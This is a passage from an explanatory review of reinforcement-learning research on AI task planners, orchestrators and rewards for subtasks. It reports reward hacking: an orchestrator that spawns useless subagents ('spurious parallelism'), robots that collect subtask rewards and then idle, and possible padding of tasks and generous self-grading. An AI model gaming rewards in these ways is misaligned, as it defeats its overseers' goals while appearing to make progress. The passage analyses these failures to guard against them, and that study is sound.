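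Both roles first learned the format by imitating GPT-5-mini on 2,325 questions. Reinforcement learning then had two stages. In the first, only the planner learned, and its reward was

R = V · (0.4C + 0.3Q + 0.3E).

V is 1 if the graph is valid and 0 if it isn't. C measures how well the plan covers a list, written in advance by another model, of what a good report should include. It is high if the plan's wording closely matches every item. Q rewards search queries that match the list without repeating each other. E rewards structure, such as searches that feed several summaries and summaries that combine several inputs. It also rewards more searches, with diminishing returns. The score for k searches is 1 − 1/k, so two score 0.5, five score 0.8 and ten score 0.9.

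In the second stage, the researchers kept the planner fixed and trained the answerer. Half of the answerer's reward depended on whether each summary covered the points the plan required, and half depended on the final report.

The trained system scored 41.8 on DeepResearchBench, 42.0 on HealthBench and 71.4 on ResearchQA-Mini, three tests of long research answers. WebExplorer-8B, the best other open system of that size, scored 36.7, 34.0 and 65.5. The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the system, with these averages over the three tests:

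| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 51.7 |
| No reward for search quality (Q) | 49.1 |
| Plan limited to a tree | 47.9 |
| Both roles trained together on the final answer | 47.4 |
| No reward for coverage (C) | 46.5 |
| No revision after the first searches | 46.4 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 46.4 |
| No reward for structure (E) | 45.4 |
| Searches feed the report directly, with no summaries | 41.2 |

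When trained without the structure reward, the system did slightly worse on average than with no reinforcement learning, though it did better on ResearchQA-Mini. Rewarding some qualities of a plan can therefore harm others. Letting the planner revise its plan helped about as much as all the reinforcement learning did, which fits Wentworth's view that people have to explore a problem before they can divide it well.

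Training both roles together instead of in two stages lowered the score by 4.3 points. That version also replaced the detailed rewards with a single reward for the final answer, so either change or both could have caused the drop.

Hussain and colleagues also tested whether the plans themselves had improved by giving plans from different planners to the same answerer, GPT-4.1. Its answers averaged 49.6 with the trained planner's plans, compared with 44.2 with plans from the planner trained only by imitation and 49.4 with plans from GPT-5 using a planning prompt. This is better evidence than any of the scores in the previous section, because the answers improved even though the planner's reward never used the final answer.

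However, the tests resemble the reward, because they also grade reports with rubrics or judge models. As is usual with such lists, C also gives a planner no credit for a requirement that the list omits. Hussain and colleagues add that matching by wording can give too much credit to a plan that is similar but incomplete.

### Keeping the workers fixed

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to act as an orchestrator that creates its own subagents. The subagents were earlier versions of the model that did not learn during this training, and the orchestrator treated their results like the output of any other tool (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026). Keeping the subagents fixed means they don't change while the orchestrator is learning how to use them, but it doesn't remove the credit problem, since a fixed subagent can still ruin a good plan.

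The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

R = λ₁ · r(parallel) + λ₂ · r(finish) + r(performance).

The reward has three parts. The first is for creating subagents, because without it the orchestrator tended towards "serial collapse", doing everything itself without testing whether dividing the task would help. A model can earn this reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, which the report calls spurious parallelism, so the second part is for subtasks that subagents finish. The third is for the final result. An orchestrator could presumably still earn the first two rewards by assigning trivial subtasks. Moonshot reduced the weights on those two, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that only the final result counted in the end.

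Moonshot also limited the number of critical steps in each attempt. At each stage, this count adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. Ten look-ups of six steps each take one agent 60 steps. If ten subagents do one look-up each at the same time, and the orchestrator takes one step, the count is 1 + 6 = 7. Adding fifty idle subagents doesn't reduce it. If one subagent gets nine of the look-ups, the count rises to 1 + 54 = 55, so splitting the work evenly keeps it lower.

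K2.5 scored 78.4% with subagents and 60.6% alone on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Most of that gap seems to come from managing context, since a single K2.5 agent that discarded its old history when its context filled up scored 74.9%. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, subagents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and let K2.5 reach a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

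These comparisons measure the benefit of using subagents. Measuring the benefit of training the orchestrator would require comparing it with an untrained orchestrator that uses the same subagents. The amount of computation also differed between the systems compared. According to Kimi's announcement, each subagent in the BrowseComp test could take up to 100 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case, but adds that the public material is not enough to reproduce the training.

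Running many subagents at once also doesn't guarantee a useful split. On *SwarmBench* (2026), K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes time savings to the orchestrator avoiding repeated work and needless waiting.

Other researchers have kept the workers fixed and trained orchestrators to make different decisions. The model in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) writes the subtasks, picks a worker for each, and lists which earlier results that worker may see, so it could learn to avoid the kind of missing input that spoiled the first version of Santos's tax experiment. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026) earns rewards for performance, low cost and "completeness", but a plan counts as complete if it is well formed and executable, so the five-step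 customer migration would qualify.

### Changing one decision at a time

Researchers can also divide credit by changing one part of a plan and keeping the rest. During training, *COLLATOR* (2026) compares two plans that differ in exactly one field and credits that field with the difference between their rewards.

In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Wu and Lu (2026) separate how to split a task from how many workers should do each part, two decisions that a single reward mixes up. A good split can fail because the planner gave a hard subtask to one worker when a group would have solved it. Their planner therefore splits the task first, then tries several ways of assigning workers to the same subtasks, such as a single worker, a debate or a review, and training compares the results.

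### Using a decomposition to train the worker

A second line of research uses a supplied decomposition to train the worker. The worker still does the whole task, and the subtasks only determine its rewards during training. Success shows that the split helps train the worker, but not that a model can learn to split tasks or that splitting makes a finished system more reliable.

*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) starts from two attempts at a science experiment that both earn a reward of 0.4. One agent failed to collect the right items, and the other collected them but misread the result. The paper's baseline, a standard method called GRPO, compares each attempt's total reward with the average of its group, so it treats both attempts alike and every action within each attempt alike.

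Their method gives the model a fixed list of four to six subtasks for each kind of task. After each attempt, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on every subtask and names the step that decided it. The attempt's reward R is then divided among the subtasks in proportion to the grades minus one:

rₖ = R · (gₖ − 1) / Σⱼ(gⱼ − 1).

If a task has just two subtasks, collecting and interpreting, the first agent might get grades of 1 and 5 on them, which give it shares of 0 and 0.4. The second agent might get 5 and 1, which give it shares of 0.4 and 0. The average share for each subtask is 0.2, so training encourages the second agent's actions around collecting, where its share is above average, and discourages those around interpreting, where its share is below average.

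The method beat GRPO by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and by 9.8 points on FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes in it. On two tests of question answering and research, the differences were within the noise. The gains came on tasks where agents often did well on one subtask and badly on another.

Unlike GRPO, the new method gives credit for subtasks and also lets the model reflect on failed attempts and retry them. The margins of error cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs. The list of subtasks took several revisions for each environment. Terzolo and colleagues recommend subtasks that are successive stages, such as planning a search and then extracting evidence. When the subtasks were broad skills such as "reasoning", the model tended to name the same decisive step for all of them.

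This method can't help if every attempt earns zero, because there is nothing to divide. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding partial progress. If failed attempts were equally likely to complete none, one or two of a task's subtasks, a group of eight failures would all earn the same reward only about once in 2,200 groups.

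Explorer-Zero also creates its own training tasks. A proposer explores an environment, announces a task and carries it out, saving the state of the environment after each subtask and at the end. A solver then attempts the task. The solver's reward is 1 if its final state matches the proposer's, and otherwise the share of subtask states it reached. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about half the time, and includes a bonus for each subtask the proposer declares.

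Liu and colleagues compared this with Self-Challenging, a method in which a fixed model writes the tasks and their tests. Success rose from 66.4% to 85.1% on ALFWorld's household tasks, from 35.7% to 42.9% on ScienceWorld, and from 51.9% to 59.7% on AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps. When they removed the subtasks but kept the exploring proposer, AppWorld success fell to 45.8%. That change affected the tasks as well as the rewards, so the drop doesn't measure the benefit of partial credit alone.

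### How many subtasks to reward

The most detailed evidence on granularity comes from robotics. In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models that turn camera images and one spoken-style command into movements of a simulated robot arm. Before training, Claude Opus 4.8 split each command into subtasks. To pack a lunch, for example, the robot must open the box, add the chicken and the apple in either order, and close the box. Code checks the simulator's state to see whether each subtask is done.

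A completed subtask earns

0.6 / (1 + T/T_d),

where T is the time the robot took and T_d is the average time in human demonstrations. A robot that matches the demonstrations earns 0.3. Completing the whole task earns another 2.0.

Reinforcement learning with StructRL raised the robot model GR00T-N1.5's success rate on 16 kitchen tasks from 38.6% to 49.1%, while the best competing method reached 41.5%. On ten easier tabletop tasks, StructRL raised the rate from 90.6% to 96.6%, and the best competing method reached 92.4%. With a second robot model, StructRL's lead over the best competing method was smaller, at 3.9 and 2.2 points.

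Yin and colleagues then varied the average number of rewarded subtasks in the kitchen tasks, training a new model each time:

| Rewarded subtasks per task | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 (whole task only) | 40.2% |
| 1 | 45.9% |
| 2.5 | 49.1% |
| 5 | 50.4% |
| 10 | 46.6% |
| 14 | 44.1% |
| 29 | 43.6% |
| 52 | 37.6% |

A single intermediate reward gave more than half of the possible gain, but using 52 was worse than using none. With 52, the robot earned rewards for events such as moving its gripper slightly closer to an apple.

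Two further tests help to explain the decline. With the same five subtasks, the researchers gave each reward slightly earlier, for example during a grasp instead of after it, and success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%. With 14 subtasks, they capped the total reward for subtasks, and success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%. The formula gives a robot working at the demonstrators' pace more reward for subtasks than for finishing the task once there are seven or more subtasks. With 52, the robot could receive 15.6 for subtasks and only 2.0 for finishing.

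Success fell from 49.1% to 45.7% when a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the subtasks instead of Claude Opus 4.8.

### Earning rewards without making progress

Some of the robots in StructRL collected their subtask rewards and then stood idle until time ran out. Subtask rewards can favour a robot that never finishes a task over one that sometimes does. For example, if a task has five subtasks worth 0.3 each and a final reward of 2.0, a robot that always completes four subtasks and then stops gets 1.2 per attempt. A robot that finishes the whole task 30% of the time, and otherwise achieves nothing, gets 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 on average, so training would favour the first robot.

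StructRL guards against this by checking the simulator's state, so a robot isn't rewarded for something that only looks like progress. In a direct comparison on the tabletop tasks, state checks led to 96.6% success, against 94.2% with a model that estimated progress from video. StructRL also rewards each subtask only once, so a robot can't get more reward by repeatedly opening and closing the box.

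Requiring prerequisites stops a robot from being rewarded for closing an empty lunch box. Adding this rule raised success in the kitchen by only 1.3 points, compared with 6.1 for the basic subtask rewards, so out-of-order rewards were probably not the main problem in these tasks. Reducing rewards for slow work discourages delay, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop a robot from idling once it has received its rewards.

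The larger reward for the whole task is a safeguard only if it exceeds the subtask rewards combined. Explorer-Zero does not meet this condition, because a solver that reaches every saved subtask state but ends in the wrong final state earns 1, the same as for success. An agent could add the right items to a shopping basket one by one, then empty it and still receive the full reward.

The proposer in Explorer-Zero earns a bonus for every subtask it declares, which gives it an incentive to pad tasks with redundant subtasks. A filter rejects two subtasks if they change the environment in the same way and have similar descriptions, but differently worded duplicates would pass. Liu and colleagues found little sign of padding, and with subtasks, a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task.

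Terzolo and colleagues guard against generous self-grading by letting the grades divide an attempt's reward among subtasks but never increase it. This doesn't fully work, because the method weights the subtasks differently when it adds their rewards back together. In ScienceWorld, a reward credited to breaking down the goal counts twice as much as the same reward credited to efficient exploration. The grades can still change how strongly training favours an attempt.

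StructRL's robots keep the extra rewards they earn. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a stricter rule leaves the best behaviour unchanged: extra rewards must track the rise and fall of some measure of progress. An agent then loses the reward if it undoes the progress, and loses whatever remains when the attempt ends. It still gets early feedback on its progress, but it can't gain from the extra rewards by stopping.

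### New workers and new tasks

A trained decomposer that works well only with the workers it trained with would need more training for every new model. DecomposeR's planner did well with GPT-4.1, a worker absent from its training, perhaps because its reward had never depended on a particular answerer. Wu and Lu report that their system also remains effective with an entirely new set of workers. In their system, a separate component tests each new worker on a fixed set of sample tasks and assigns the subtasks, so the planner needs no information about the workers.

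Wu and Lu's planner splits the task before it has any information about the workers, so it can't make the pieces smaller for weaker ones. It can only assign more workers to a piece that none of them is likely to do well. The right split often depends on which workers will do the task, so a planner that can serve any set of workers may not be the best one for a particular set.

Transfer to new tasks looks weaker, at least for robots. On 16 long kitchen tasks that it had not practised, Yin and colleagues' trained model succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the best competing method and 3.5% before reinforcement learning. On 65 short, single-skill tasks left out of this training, success rose from 17.0% to 20.5%. The robots seem to have improved at individual movements without learning much about how to combine them in new ways. However, StructRL trains workers, so this result is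 only weak evidence about whether a trained decomposer could split an unfamiliar task.

Explorer-Zero's agents transferred from tasks they had invented to tasks people had written, though the environments stayed the same. DecomposeR's planner was tested on new questions, but they all called for a researched report. A harder test would be to train a planner on research questions and then have it plan a data migration.

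### Average scores and repeated runs

Most of these studies report averages over several runs. Yin and colleagues evaluated their kitchen robot three times and got a mean of 49.2% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The average is stable across runs but, as in the tax study, it doesn't show whether the same tasks succeed each time.

Liu and colleagues also report a second AppWorld score, which comes closest to testing consistency. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each with three variants of the same task, and this score counts a scenario only if the agent solves all three. Explorer-Zero's larger agent solved 59.7% of individual tasks and 39.3% of complete scenarios, compared with 51.9% and 32.3% for Self-Challenging. If the agent had an independent 59.7% chance of solving each variant, it would complete only 21% of scenarios, so its successes cluster in certain scenarios. But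 the variants differ in their details, and none of these results is a pass^k score, which would measure how often an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task.
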